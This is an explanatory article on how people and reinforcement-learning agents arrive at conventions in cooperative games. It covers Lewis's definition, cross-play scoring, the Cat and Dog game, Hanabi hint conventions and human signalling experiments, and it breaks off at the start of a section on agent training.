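# How people and learned agents establish conventions in cooperative games

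## What is a convention, and why do cooperative games need one?

In a cooperative game, all the players share one score. Many such games have several good ways to play, each of which works when the whole team follows it but fails when half the team follows another. Teams in these games need a convention, which is a regularity in how partners act or how they read each other's actions. It works because all of them follow it, though a different one would have worked too. Keeping to one side of the road is the standard example.

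Philosophers have written about how conventions arise since at least the eighteenth century, when David Hume described two men rowing a boat in a common rhythm without having promised each other anything. Computer scientists took up the question when they began to train artificial agents for cooperative games. Such an agent usually learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Its training partner is usually a copy of itself. People mostly begin with something they already share, such as a language or a sense of which option stands out, and adjust it in small steps. The agent has no such starting point, and the convention it reaches may work perfectly with its copies but be useless with any other partner.

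### Lewis's account

Most later work starts from the account David Lewis gave in *Convention* (1969). Lewis was answering another philosopher, W. V. Quine, who doubted that language could rest on convention. Conventions look like agreements, and people would already have needed a language to make the first agreement. Lewis avoided this problem by defining convention without mentioning agreement.

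He begins with what he calls a coordination problem. Several people drive on the same winding two-lane roads. They care little which lane they use as long as everyone uses the same one, but if some drive on the left and some on the right, everyone is in danger. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) restates the simplest form of the game: two players each choose A or B, and each receives 1 if the choices match and 0 if they do not. With these payoffs, two drivers both choosing left is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing right. In an equilibrium, no player could have done better by changing only their own action.

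A coordination problem needs at least two equilibria. With only one, sensible players who understood the situation would find it without help. Even two may not be enough, because in some games players who aim at different equilibria still reach a good outcome, so they don't need to predict each other's choices. Lewis therefore also requires that in at least two of the equilibria, each player would do strictly worse by deviating alone. In driving, everyone keeping left and everyone keeping right are two such equilibria.

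Lewis's first definition is roughly that a regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring coordination problem is a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. By this definition, driving on the right is a convention in the United States, as driving on the left was in Sweden before 1967. The police also punish people who drive on the wrong side, which gives drivers a second reason to conform. Lewis thinks this changes very little, because a driver who expected everyone else to drive on the left would do so too, regardless of the police.

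The people who follow a convention need not all do the same thing. In Oberlin, Ohio, Lewis's home town, local telephone calls used to cut out without warning after three minutes, so residents got into the habit of having the original caller ring back while the other person waited. The opposite habit would have worked almost as well, because it also had exactly one person ringing back. Most conventions in cooperative games also give the players different roles, with one sending a signal and the other acting on it.

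Lewis's final definition requires more than his first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), the members must have roughly the same preferences, each must want any remaining person to conform once the others do, and some incompatible regularity could have served in the same way. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

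Critics have disputed nearly every part of this account. Margaret Gilbert objected that conventions are norms for how people ought to behave, which an account based on preferences and expectations leaves out. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, so its arbitrariness must depend on the situation, not on what the members believe about it.

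Burge's objection is the one that matters for artificial agents, because it is doubtful that a trained neural network expects anything of its partner, let alone that it expects its partner to expect something. For such agents, it is enough to define a convention as a regularity that depends on everyone following it and has an alternative, without requiring anyone to hold particular beliefs or expectations. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) uses the word in roughly this way. Its agents learn without explicitly encoding any convention, and the paper describes talk of an agent's conventions as a convenient abstraction.

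### Policies, equilibria and two kinds of score

AI researchers study conventions in common-payoff games, where every player always receives the same reward, so no player can gain at a partner's expense. The difficulty comes entirely from the players seeing different things and being unsure what their partners will do. Researchers usually model such a game as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which formally describes a situation that changes as the players act and that each player sees only in part.

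A policy is a rule that gives a player's action, or probabilities over several actions, for every history the player might have observed. A joint policy consists of one policy for each player in the team. J is a joint policy's average score over any randomness in the game and the policies.

Now take two agents, A and B, that learned separately, and suppose that each can sit in either seat of a two-player game. A₁ is the policy that agent A follows in the first seat and A₂ the policy it follows in the second. The self-play score of A is what it earns with a copy of itself:

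J(A, A) = J(A₁, A₂)

The cross-play score is what A and B earn together. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, average it over the two ways of seating them:

J(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

The averaging matters when the two players have different roles, since A might be easy to follow when sending signals but hopeless at receiving them. A low cross-play score J(A, B) could mean that the agents have clashing conventions, or that B plays badly with everyone. If J(A, A) and J(B, B) are both high, then both agents are competent and the low J(A, B) means they are incompatible.

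This pattern cannot arise between equilibrium players in chess, Go or two-player poker, the games where computers first became famous. These are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game can have many equilibria, but Bard and colleagues point out that they are interchangeable, so each player can take its strategy from a different equilibrium without changing either player's result.

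To prove this, let u be the amount that the first player wins and the second loses, and let (x, y) and (x′, y′) be two equilibria. Since x is a best reply to y, u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y). Since y′ is a best reply to x′, and the second player wants u to be small, u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′). The same two steps with the equilibria swapped give u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y). Together, these inequalities imply that all four quantities are equal. A poker program can therefore compute any equilibrium without knowing how its opponent prepared and still have a guarantee on its worst-case result.

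In a common-payoff game, the second player wants u to be large. This reverses the second step to u(x′, y) ≤ u(x′, y′), so the inequalities no longer form a circle, and u(x′, y) can be very low. For example, if one driver follows the both-left equilibrium and the other follows the both-right equilibrium, they collide even though each is playing an equilibrium policy.

A joint policy can also be in equilibrium without being good. Bard and colleagues describe a case in which no player tries to convey anything and every player ignores whatever the others might convey. No player gains by changing alone, because the others would ignore any signal and are sending none to listen to. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. A team can stay in one indefinitely even when much better joint policies exist.

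### Cat and Dog

A very small game shows the whole problem. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, introduced it, and it has since acquired the name Cat and Dog. Alice and Bob are on opposite sides of a wall. Alice sees an animal, which is at random either a cat or a dog, and Bob does not. Alice moves first and has these options:

- bail out, which ends the game with a score of 1;
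- remove the wall at a cost of 5, so that Bob can see the animal;
- turn on a light on Bob's side, at no cost;
- leave the light off, also at no cost.

If Alice hasn't bailed out, Bob then guesses the animal or bails out himself. A correct guess adds 10 to the joint score, a wrong guess subtracts 10, and bailing out adds 0.5.

Bob needs only one bit of information, and Alice can send it with the light without reducing the reward. The best joint policies therefore use the light, and there are two of them. In one, "on" means cat and "off" means dog; in the other, the meanings are reversed. Leaving the light off is also a signal, and carries as much information as turning it on. Both policies earn 10 every time. Removing the wall also lets Bob collect his 10 for certain, but it subtracts 5, which leaves 5. The rules of the game give no reason to prefer one code over the other.

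The table gives the joint score for each pairing of an Alice with a Bob, assuming that any Bob who can see the animal names it correctly.

| | Bob reads "on" as cat | Bob reads "on" as dog | Bob bails out at any signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice turns the light on for a cat | 10 | −10 | 0.5 |
| Alice turns the light on for a dog | −10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Alice removes the wall | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Alice bails out | 1 | 1 | 1 |

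A team trained on the first code and a team trained on the second each score 10 in self-play, the maximum. Their cross-play score is −10, the lowest possible without also losing points for removing the wall. A third team, whose Alice removes the wall and whose Bob bails out when he sees only a light, scores 5 in self-play. Paired with either of the other teams, it averages 2.75, since it scores 5 when it supplies Alice and 0.5 when it supplies Bob.

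Removing the wall is also an equilibrium if Bob bails out whenever Alice signals, because Alice would then earn less by doing anything else. A team that has settled on one code cannot move to the other by a small change. Suppose Alice changes only her response to a cat, so that she now leaves the light off for both animals. Bob, still following the old code, answers "dog" every time. If cats and dogs are equally common, the average score falls from 10 to 0. Bard and colleagues point out that in Hanabi, how well a signal works depends on which other situations share it, so one cannot judge a change to a code one piece at a time.

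What should Alice do when she meets a Bob she does not know? Let p be the probability that he shares her code, and suppose for now that otherwise he holds the opposite one. Signalling then earns, on average,

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

and removing the wall earns 5. Signalling is better only if 20p − 10 > 5, which means p > 0.75. At p = 0.5, where Alice has no idea which code Bob uses, signalling earns 0, and she would do better to bail out for 1. It takes p > 0.55 for the light even to beat bailing out.

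Lewis made the same kind of calculation for coordination problems in general. In one of his examples, two players get 3 each if they match on one action and 1 each if they match on the other, but a player who tries for the 3 while the partner plays safe leaves both with −26. Trying for the 3 makes sense only with more than 0.9 confidence that the partner will too. Lewis also noticed that the confidence a player needs can depend on how the partner is likely to fail. This is true in Cat and Dog. If every Bob who does not share Alice's code bailed out on seeing a signal, signalling would earn 10p + 0.5(1 − p), and the threshold would drop from 0.75 to about 0.47.

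Alice should probably not count on such caution. By the time Bob moves, the wall can no longer be removed. Not guessing would earn only 0.5, so he does better to guess if he is more than 52.5 per cent confident of what the light means. He will therefore act on even a slight leaning towards the wrong code.

The outcome therefore depends on what determines p. If Alice and Bob had talked beforehand, they could have agreed on a code, and p would be close to 1. Lewis treats such agreement as one of several ways to produce matching expectations. A shared history of play would also work, as would a focal point, an option that stands out and that each player expects the other to notice. Without some such source of shared expectations, the symmetry of the game leaves p at 0.5. Hu and colleagues observed about the same rate in separately trained agents, with roughly half the pairings scoring 10 and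 the rest −10.

The symmetry may be less perfect in practice than in theory. Some philosophers, including Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends partly on how likely each solution is to emerge. If 80 per cent of Bobs happened to read "on" as cat, an Alice who knew this would be right to use the light. The payoffs would be the same, so her better prospects would come entirely from how her possible partners read the signal, which she would have to know before the game began.

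AI researchers use the term zero-shot coordination for cooperating with an independently trained partner at first meeting, with no prior agreement on the particular game. The agents' designers may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on what a light means. Under these conditions, Alice's best option in Cat and Dog is to remove the wall and accept 5. Ad-hoc teamwork is the somewhat looser task of cooperating with unfamiliar partners after little or no experience of them.

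### Hanabi

Cat and Dog has one signal and one guess. Most research on conventions in learned agents uses the card game Hanabi, which is much richer and takes two to five players. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's hand except their own.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and each correctly placed card is worth a point, for a maximum of 25. With two or three players each holds five cards; with more players each holds four. On a turn a player does one of the following:

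- gives a hint, which uses up one of the team's eight hint tokens. The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one partner's hand that match it. The hint must match at least one card.
- discards a card and draws a new one, which recovers a token.
- plays a card. If it is the next card its stack needs, it goes on the stack, and completing a stack recovers a token. If not, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives.

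The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when every player has had one final turn after someone draws the last card.

Players have to make a hint mean more than it literally states, because the number of hints is limited. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 in a game: the eight it starts with, at most 17 recovered by discarding, and four from finished stacks. Larger teams get fewer. The team has 25 cards to place, and a player usually needs to know both a card's colour and its rank to identify it fully. Some hints touch several cards at once, which helps, but the team still has too few to tell everyone everything.

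In an example from Bard and colleagues, a partner holds a red 1, no red card is on the table yet, and the active player tells the partner which card is red. Taken literally, the hint leaves ten possible cards (fewer if the partner can see other red cards), and only the three 1s would be safe to play. But the partner can ask why anyone would use a scarce token to share that fact. The most likely reason is that the card is playable now, so the partner plays it without being told its rank. A team can turn this inference into a rule. In an example from Hu and colleagues, players agree to name a card's colour only when the card is playable, so "green" also means "playable".

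Other rules would work too. One team might use a colour hint to mean "play this", and another might use the same hint to mean "keep this". Players often need to warn a partner who is about to discard the last copy of an important card, and they can only do so with a hint about colour or rank. Once both green 2s are in the discard pile, for example, the team can no longer score four of the points. But if a player from the first team receives this warning from a player on the second, they will try to play the card. The play fails, and the team loses both a life and the card that the hint was meant to protect.

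Hayler and colleagues regard Cat and Dog as an abstraction of Hanabi, and the two games correspond fairly closely. Spending two hint tokens to give both a card's colour and its rank is like removing the wall, since both sacrifice more but are safe with any partner. Relying on one hint to convey what would otherwise take two is like using the light. The main difference is that every hint in Hanabi uses up a token and a turn, while using the light sacrifices nothing. Experienced Hanabi players also use conventions that require several inferences, such as the finesse, in which a hint about one card prompts a player to play a different card.

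Under Hanabi's published rules, a team that loses its third life scores 0, however many cards it has placed. Much of the early research on Hanabi replaced this strict scoring with partial scoring, which credits the team with the cards it placed before the game ended. A team that makes its third mistake with 18 cards on the table thus scores 0 under strict scoring and 18 under partial scoring. The choice matters most in cross-play, where misread hints are a common cause of lost lives. Partners who understood each other for most of the game may still average near 0 under strict scoring. Partial scoring may give a team a respectable average even if it lost all its lives in nearly every game.

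Bard and colleagues adopted the strict rule, which sets the score to 0 after the third lost life, and so did Hu and colleagues. Hayler and colleagues note that Ramesh and colleagues did not apply this rule when they tested language models at Hanabi in 2026, so the average of about 15 points that their strongest agents reached is not comparable with strict scores.

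## How do people arrive at a convention?

People playing their first game of Hanabi have not agreed on what a hint means. They have a common language, a sense of which options stand out, and a habit of asking why someone acted as they did. Some may also know a system that other players taught them.

When people play cards together, it is hard to tell how much they already knew and how much they learned from each other. Experimenters have separated the two by asking people to match a stranger's choice just once, which leaves no time for learning, or by giving them meaningless symbols, so that they have very little prior knowledge to use.

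### Options that stand out

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how an informal sample of people answered one-off matching problems. He asked where they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not agreed on a place and could not communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon as the time. He also asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they and their partner gave the same answer. Of 42 people, 36 said heads. Two people drawn at random from the 42 would match about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if each had tossed a coin.

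Noon and heads are focal points, but people may say "heads" out of habit, without thinking about a partner. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested this in *The Nature of Salience* (1994) by putting the same questions to two groups. They asked one group to give any answer they liked and paid the other for matching an unknown partner. Asked to name any day of the year, about 6 per cent of those answering freely wrote 25 December, compared with about 44 per cent of those trying to match. Asked to name a flower, about 35 per cent of the first group and 67 per cent of the second chose the rose. Heads was already the answer of 76 per cent of those answering freely, and the incentive to match raised this only to 87 per cent, so habit explains much of Schelling's coin result.

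People asked to write any positive number most often wrote 7, while people trying to match a partner's number most often wrote 1. If the second group had only been guessing which number would come to a partner's mind, they would probably have written 7 too. They seem instead to have looked for a rule that picks out a single answer and that a partner doing the same would also find, such as "take the first". Schelling had described focal points in much this way. The method still depends on shared knowledge. Christmas Day, for example, is an obvious date only among people who expect each other to think of Christmas.

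A focal point also has to be popular enough for the game. In Cat and Dog, Alice should use the light only if she is more than 75 per cent confident that Bob shares her code. Suppose most people would naturally take "on" to mean cat, because cat comes first in the game's name. If this reading were as popular as heads was with Schelling's respondents, at 86 per cent, Alice should use the light even with a stranger. If it were only as popular as the rose, at 67 per cent, she should remove the wall instead, even though she would be right about which reading was most popular.

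Once people have solved a coordination problem, the solution stands out the next time. Lewis regarded precedent as a focal point that needs no distinguishing feature except having worked before. But the next situation is never quite the same. If "red" meant "play this card" when it pointed out one card, players still have to decide what it means when it points out two. Several rules fit the precedent equally well, and people rely on a shared sense of which is the natural one.

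Some Hanabi conventions seem to have developed through group consensus. *An Exercise in Rational Cooperation and Communication*, an essay that introduces the game to new players, describes online players reaching norms this way, such as discarding from the right of the hand, and compares these norms to Schelling's focal points. The choice of side is arbitrary, but agreeing on one lets a partner see which card will be discarded next and warn the player if it should be kept.

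### Reasoning about intent

Beginners at Hanabi coordinate better than focal points would explain. Bard and colleagues report that people with no experience point out playable cards in their first game, because they realise that their partners cannot see those cards. Beginners also play cards that they have only partly identified, trusting that their partner had a reason for the hint. Bard and colleagues concede that this observation is hard to quantify, but anyone who has taught the game will probably recognise it.

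The philosopher Paul Grice described the same kind of inference in conversation. In his account, listeners assume that a speaker is trying to help by saying what is relevant and saying enough, and they work out what the speaker must mean if that is true. Someone who asks where to buy petrol and is told "there's a garage round the corner" concludes that the garage is open and sells petrol, although the speaker stated neither.

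*Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) describes a simple case in which the 1s of some colours are on the table and a player is told that their leftmost card is a 2. Most players would assume the card is playable, though the hint did not mention its colour.

Suppose that the red and blue 1s are on the table, the other three stacks are empty, and the player can see no 2s. Taken literally, the hint that a card is a 2 leaves all five colours equally likely, so the card has a 40 per cent chance of being playable. Now suppose that a sensible partner is five times as likely to give this hint about a playable 2 as about an unplayable one. The odds that the card is playable rise from 2:3 to 10:3, a probability of about 77 per cent.

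The partner can go through the same reasoning and has a strong reason not to point out an unplayable 2, because the player would probably play it and lose a life. If this makes the partner twenty times as likely to give the hint for a playable 2 as for an unplayable one, the odds that the card is playable are 40:3, a probability of 93 per cent. The more reliably one player gives hints this way, the more safely the other can trust them, and the pair ends up with a convention that neither proposed.

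This reasoning can't help players choose between the two codes in Cat and Dog, because a light has no literal meaning and both codes are equally consistent with Alice trying to help. In Hanabi, a hint does have a literal meaning and the players know which cards the team needs, so some readings make more sense than others.

### A finesse, step by step

The finesse shows where players can no longer rely on reasoning about intent and need a convention. In an example from Bard and colleagues, with names added, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan take turns in that order. The white 1 is on the table and the red stack is empty. Bob's most recently drawn card is the red 1 and one of Carol's cards is the red 2, but neither knows their own card.

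1. Alice tells Carol which of her cards is a 2. This uses one token.
2. Bob can see that the card is the red 2, which is not playable yet. He can also see that Carol will be misled. The only 2 that the team could play at the moment is the white one, so Carol will assume that she holds it and play it on her turn.
3. Bob asks himself why Alice would lead Carol into losing a life. Her hint makes sense if the red 1 will be on the table before Carol moves. Only Bob moves before Carol, so he must be holding the red 1.
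4. Bob plays his newest card, although nobody has told him anything about it. It is the red 1.
5. Carol plays her 2. She may still think it is white, or she may have worked out from Bob's surprising move that it is red. Both are now playable, so it doesn't matter which she believes.

Alice's team has played two cards using one token. Without the finesse, it would normally need two hints, one for Bob and one for Carol.

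Bard and colleagues say that players could work out this hint without established conventions if they assume that everyone is trying to be useful. That seems right up to the third step. Bob can infer from Alice's intent that he has the red 1, but not which of his four cards it is. If he picked at random, he would be right one time in four. The team needs a rule such as "it is the newest card", though "it is the oldest card" would also work if everyone followed it. The newest card may well be the more natural choice because it has just changed, but Bob has to know that Alice thinks so too.

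Bob also has to trust Alice, because her hint could be a mistake. He can dismiss that possibility if she is an expert, but if she is a beginner it may be the more likely explanation. If Bob does not recognise the finesse and discards instead, Carol plays the red 2 onto an empty stack, and the team loses a life and one of its two red 2s. In a team that uses the finesse, Carol can also take an ordinary move by Bob as evidence that her 2 really is white.

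Hanabi beginners start without a shared set of conventions for the game. The ways of reasoning they share from ordinary conversation give them only part of one on their own.

### Taught systems and unwritten rules

Many experienced players learn the rest of their conventions from other people. The best-documented system belongs to the H-Group, a community that started in February 2016 and plays on the website Hanab Live. Its members agree on conventions before a game begins. As the list grew, they wrote it down, with a guide for beginners. They invite other groups to adopt all or part of the system.

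In *The depth of Hanabi*, the blogger vEnhance (2023), an H-Group member, describes moving from casual play to the group's conventions. The blogger learned the game at a summer mathematics camp, where players had little strategy. They played their cards from left to right, took a hint as an instruction to play every card it touched, and used some form of the finesse. The blogger began learning the H-Group conventions in August 2020 and won far more often with even the basic ones. This is one player's recollection, and some of the improvement must have come from practice.

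A written system gives strangers conventions that they would otherwise have to develop over a long partnership. A first game between two members is quite unlike zero-shot coordination, because they have in effect agreed beforehand on how to play this particular game. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) use game records from this community and find that its members misplay cards far less often than the literal content of the hints would predict. They warn that such records are a poor guide to how people in general play, because these players have learned a system.

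Players disagree about which conventions to teach. *Post changes in the Hanabi forum before editing*, a discussion page on the gaming site Board Game Arena, includes a request that contributors seek consensus before changing the site's advice, because many conventions are in circulation, including several versions of the finesse. One contributor objects to teaching novices conventions that very few people use. Even if those conventions are excellent, a newcomer who learns them will rarely meet a partner who understands them. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) makes the wider point that clashing conventions hinder both people and programs when they play with unfamiliar partners.

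Written conventions also leave out much of what happens at the table. MediaCommons' *Watch what you (don't) say*, which uses Hanabi as its example, notes that experienced players have to teach newcomers norms of interaction as well as formal rules. In *The Hidden Rules of Hanabi*, Sidji, Smith and Rogerson (2023) watched three groups of mixed skill and traced their success to several unwritten practices. Players used the way they handled and arranged the physical cards, took on roles within the group, coordinated their play, and kept negotiating the rules as they went.

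Three groups are too few to show how common these practices are, but they do suggest that an account of Hanabi based only on what each player infers from each hint is incomplete. Unlike an agent that sees only moves and scores, a group of people can stop after a bad round and discuss what "red" should have meant. That conversation can fix in a minute a misunderstanding that would take many rounds to settle by trial and error.

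### Building a code from meaningless symbols

In experiments with signalling games, people have to do without most of this help. In the simplest version, a sender sees which of two states has occurred and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees the signal and chooses one of two acts. Both succeed if the act fits the state. This is Cat and Dog with only the light. The animal is the state, the light is the signal and Bob's guess is the act. Researchers call it a 2 × 2 × 2 game because it has two states, two signals and two acts.

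Cochran and Barrett (2020), in *How signaling conventions are established*, ran sixteen sessions of twelve people. A computer assigned six to be senders and six to be receivers, and randomly re-paired them every round without revealing who was playing with whom. After each round, both players saw the state, the signal, the act and whether they succeeded. They could not see other pairs' results or a record of their own past results. A game usually lasted 60 rounds. Each player received $7 for taking part and, for two randomly chosen rounds of each game, $4 for a success or $1 for a failure.

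Cochran and Barrett tried to remove every focal point. They chose symbols that were mirror images of each other or were themselves symmetrical, shuffled the order of the buttons for each person in each round, and avoided the words "sender" and "receiver". They also varied the number of signals, with these results:

| Game (states × signals × acts) | Best possible success rate | Sessions that came close to it |
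|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 × 2 | 100% | 7 of 8 |
| 2 × 3 × 2 | 100% | 6 of 8 |
| 2 × 6 × 2 | 100% | 5 of 8 |
| 3 × 2 × 3 | 67% | 3 of 12 |

Most groups with enough signals built a working code from scratch within 60 rounds, though few reached perfect success, because some players forgot, experimented or refused to change. When there were more signals than states, groups usually ended up with synonyms. Each sender typically used one signal per state, but different senders preferred different signals, so receivers had to remember them all. Receivers sometimes understood a rare signal and then got it wrong when it reappeared several rounds later.

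Simple reinforcement, a standard model of trial-and-error learning, can be pictured with urns. The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball for each signal. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state, sends that signal, and puts the ball back. If the round succeeds, the sender adds another ball of the same kind. The receiver does the same with one urn for each signal, filled with balls for the acts. Successful choices gradually become more likely, and in the 2 × 2 × 2 game with equally likely states, the process almost certainly ends in a shared code.

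The urn model is slow, however. In simulations of Cochran and Barrett's set-up it needs a few thousand plays, and people were about a hundred times faster. The model also predicts the wrong behaviour after a player's first success. At that point the urn holds two balls for the successful choice and one for the other, so the model predicts that the player will repeat the choice two thirds of the time. Senders and receivers in the 2 × 2 × 2 game repeated it about 90 per cent of the time. With six signals, the model predicts that a sender will repeat the choice 29 per cent of the time, but senders did so 83 per cent of the time.

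Cochran and Barrett propose that people instead use a rule they call win-stay/lose-shift with inertia. A player has one response to each thing they might see, and keeps it after a success. The player counts consecutive failures separately for each thing, and switches to a different response when the count reaches i, the player's inertia. With i = 1 this is ordinary win-stay/lose-shift, in which the player switches after a single failure.

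In an example of the rule, a single Alice and a single Bob play Cat and Dog, starting with opposite codes. Alice turns the light on for a cat and leaves it off for a dog, while Bob reads "on" as dog and "off" as cat. Alice has an inertia of 3 and Bob an inertia of 2.

| Round | Animal | Light | Bob's guess | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | on | dog | Nothing: one failure each with cat and "on" |
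| 2 | dog | off | cat | Nothing: one failure each with dog and "off" |
| 3 | cat | on | dog | Bob's second failure with "on": he now reads it as cat |
| 4 | cat | on | cat | Success: Alice's count for cat returns to zero |
| 5 | dog | off | cat | Bob's second failure with "off": he now reads it as dog |
| 6 | dog | off | dog | Success: they share a code |
| 7 | cat | on | dog (a slip) | Nothing: one failure is not enough |
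| 8 | cat | on | cat | Success: the code has survived |

Bob had less inertia than Alice, so he gave way and the pair ended up with her code. If both had an inertia of 1, they would never reach a shared code from this starting point, whatever order the animals came in. Each failure would make both change at once, like two people who keep stepping the same way in a corridor. Inertia also kept the players from abandoning a working code after the slip in round 7, as both would have done under ordinary win-stay/lose-shift.

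This is a form of local search, since a player changes one response and leaves the others alone. People searched somewhat more cleverly than the rule requires. When senders switched signals, they tended to choose one they were not already using for another state. In the 2 × 2 × 2 game, where no signal was free, some swapped their two signals. Senders did not know which signal should mean what, but they knew that a useful code gives different states different signals, so they avoided trying many useless codes.

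Senders were slightly slower to change than receivers. One sender said afterwards that her strategy was to pick a code and let the receivers learn it. Three senders never changed their initial choices, but every receiver changed at least once. A convention between equals may therefore depend more on who is less willing to change than on any advantage of the code.

The evidence for the rule is good but not conclusive. Simulated players with an inertia of 2 matched the success rates of the converging 2 × 2 × 2 groups more than eight times as closely as simulated players using simple reinforcement. But Cochran and Barrett found the rule by looking for patterns in the same data, and they compared it with the most basic form of reinforcement. They acknowledge that larger rewards and some punishment for failure would bring reinforcement closer to what people did. Inertia is also hard to measure,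 because a player who would have switched after five failures usually succeeds before then. It differed between people and tended to grow during a game, so the rule can fit many kinds of behaviour. Some people still did not fit it. At least one seemed to try small changes and keep those that helped, and others used strategies that Cochran and Barrett could not identify.

### Shortening a description

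Most people who need a new convention can talk to each other, unlike these subjects. In *Referring as a Collaborative Process* (1986), Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs studied how a convention grows out of ordinary language. The two people in each of eight pairs sat on either side of a screen, each with the same twelve abstract figures made from tangram pieces. One person, the director, had the figures in a certain order and described them so that the partner could put them in the same order. Each pair did this six times, with the figures in a new order each time.

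The directors used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 in the sixth. One director first described a figure as a person ice-skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the end called it "the ice skater". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs treat the first description as a proposal, which the partner could accept, question or improve. Once both had accepted a way of seeing the figure, a short phrase was enough to identify it.

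The phrase "the ice skater" is a convention, since another pair might have seen a ballerina in the same figure. This pair reached it without a period of failure. The long description worked straight away because both people spoke English, and each shorter version kept part of one that had already worked. In Cat and Dog, Alice can safely remove the wall, but this teaches Bob nothing about the light, so she cannot get from removing the wall to using the light by leaving out a little at a time.

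Changing a director's partner can help show whether the director is simply getting better at describing the figures, whoever is listening. In *From Partners to Populations* (2023), which also presents a model of what a speaker learns from each conversation, Robert Hawkins and colleagues put people in groups of four, and each person played a repeated description game with the other three in turn. Descriptions became shorter with each partner and longer again when a new partner arrived, which practice alone would not explain. But the new descriptions did not return to their original length, and they started shorter with each successive partner. People had evidently learned something about both their current partner and the group.

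The model represents these as two levels of belief. Let φₖ stand for how partner k uses words, Θ for how people in the population tend to use them, and Dₖ for what has happened so far in conversations with partner k. The speaker's beliefs after meeting several partners are then

P(Θ, φ₁, φ₂, … | D₁, D₂, …) ∝ P(Θ) × P(φ₁ | Θ) P(D₁ | φ₁) × P(φ₂ | Θ) P(D₂ | φ₂) × …

The first factor is the speaker's prior belief about the population. For each partner, P(φₖ | Θ) represents how closely individuals follow the population, and P(Dₖ | φₖ) represents how well a way of using words explains that partner's behaviour. Evidence about one partner therefore changes the speaker's beliefs about that partner a lot, and beliefs about everyone else less.

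A simplified version for Cat and Dog shows how this works. Suppose that Alice has met ten Bobs, eight of whom read "on" as cat. She estimates a 0.8 probability that the next stranger will too, so signalling is worth an average of 20 × 0.8 − 10 = 6, more than the 5 she would get by removing the wall. The next Bob turns out to read "on" as dog. If they play again, she should use his code with him, but her estimate for the population falls only to 8/11, or about 0.73. Signalling to another stranger is now worth about 4.5, so she should remove the wall instead. If she had met a hundred Bobs, eighty of whom read "on" as cat, the same surprise would lower her estimate only to 0.79, and she should keep using the light with strangers.

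In a model like this, the shared convention that people start from is a summary of their earlier dealings with individuals. Alice learned what a light normally means from ten Bobs who were once strangers to her, and a language is a much larger summary of the same kind. Cochran and Barrett's subjects had no such history with their symbols, so their behaviour is probably a better guide than the description games to how people invent a code. The description games probably tell us more about how people normally acquire one.

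### When groups fail or get stuck

In one of the sessions where Cochran and Barrett's subjects had enough signals but still failed, several senders kept using conflicting codes. The receivers did not know which sender they were facing, so they could not learn both. Over 60 rounds, the group succeeded only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. In another unsuccessful session, one sender used the same signal for different states and sometimes dropped a signal right after it worked.

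Most groups failed at the 3 × 2 × 3 game. With two signals for three states, even the best code fails a third of the time, so a player who changes after a few failures will keep abandoning good codes. Thirty extra rounds did not help. Simple reinforcement is very slow but does well here in the long run, because a few failures cannot outweigh a long record of success. In simulations of the same six-sender, six-receiver game, it came very close to the best possible success rate. The three human groups that succeeded were exactly those that had already built good codes in two easier games and played this one last. They may have realised by then that perfect success was impossible, or they may just have been better players.

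Groups can also coordinate successfully on a poor option. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil showed this in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Each player chose a whole number from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (the lowest number anyone chose) − 0.10 × (the player's own number).

Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whichever number it is, but each player earns 1.30 if all choose 7 and only 0.70 if all choose 1. In groups of about fifteen, nearly three quarters of the players were choosing 1 by the tenth round. Most pairs who stayed together ended up choosing 7. Group size matters because a single cautious player is enough to lower everyone's earnings. Even if each of 15 partners were 95 per cent likely to choose 7, all of them would do so only 46 per cent of the time. The game is not fully cooperative,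 since players bear the cost of their own number, but a similar fear of being let down can keep a Hanabi team from trying the finesse.

The casual Hanabi rule that a hint means "play every card it touches" is another convention that works up to a point. It is easy to remember and gets cards played. But a team that follows it strictly cannot use a hint to protect a card that a partner is about to discard, because the partner will play it. As with the two codes in Cat and Dog, one player cannot fix this alone, because the players have to change how they give and read hints at the same time. People can do this by talking between games or by learning a system such as the H-Group's. Players may still bend the rules of such a system later, as vEnhance recalls them starting to do in harder variants of the game.

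## How do reinforcement learning agents arrive at a convention?

A reinforcement learning agent starts with a list of legal actions and a score, but none of the things that people share. It has to learn everything else by playing a very large number of games with copies of itself.

### The training loop

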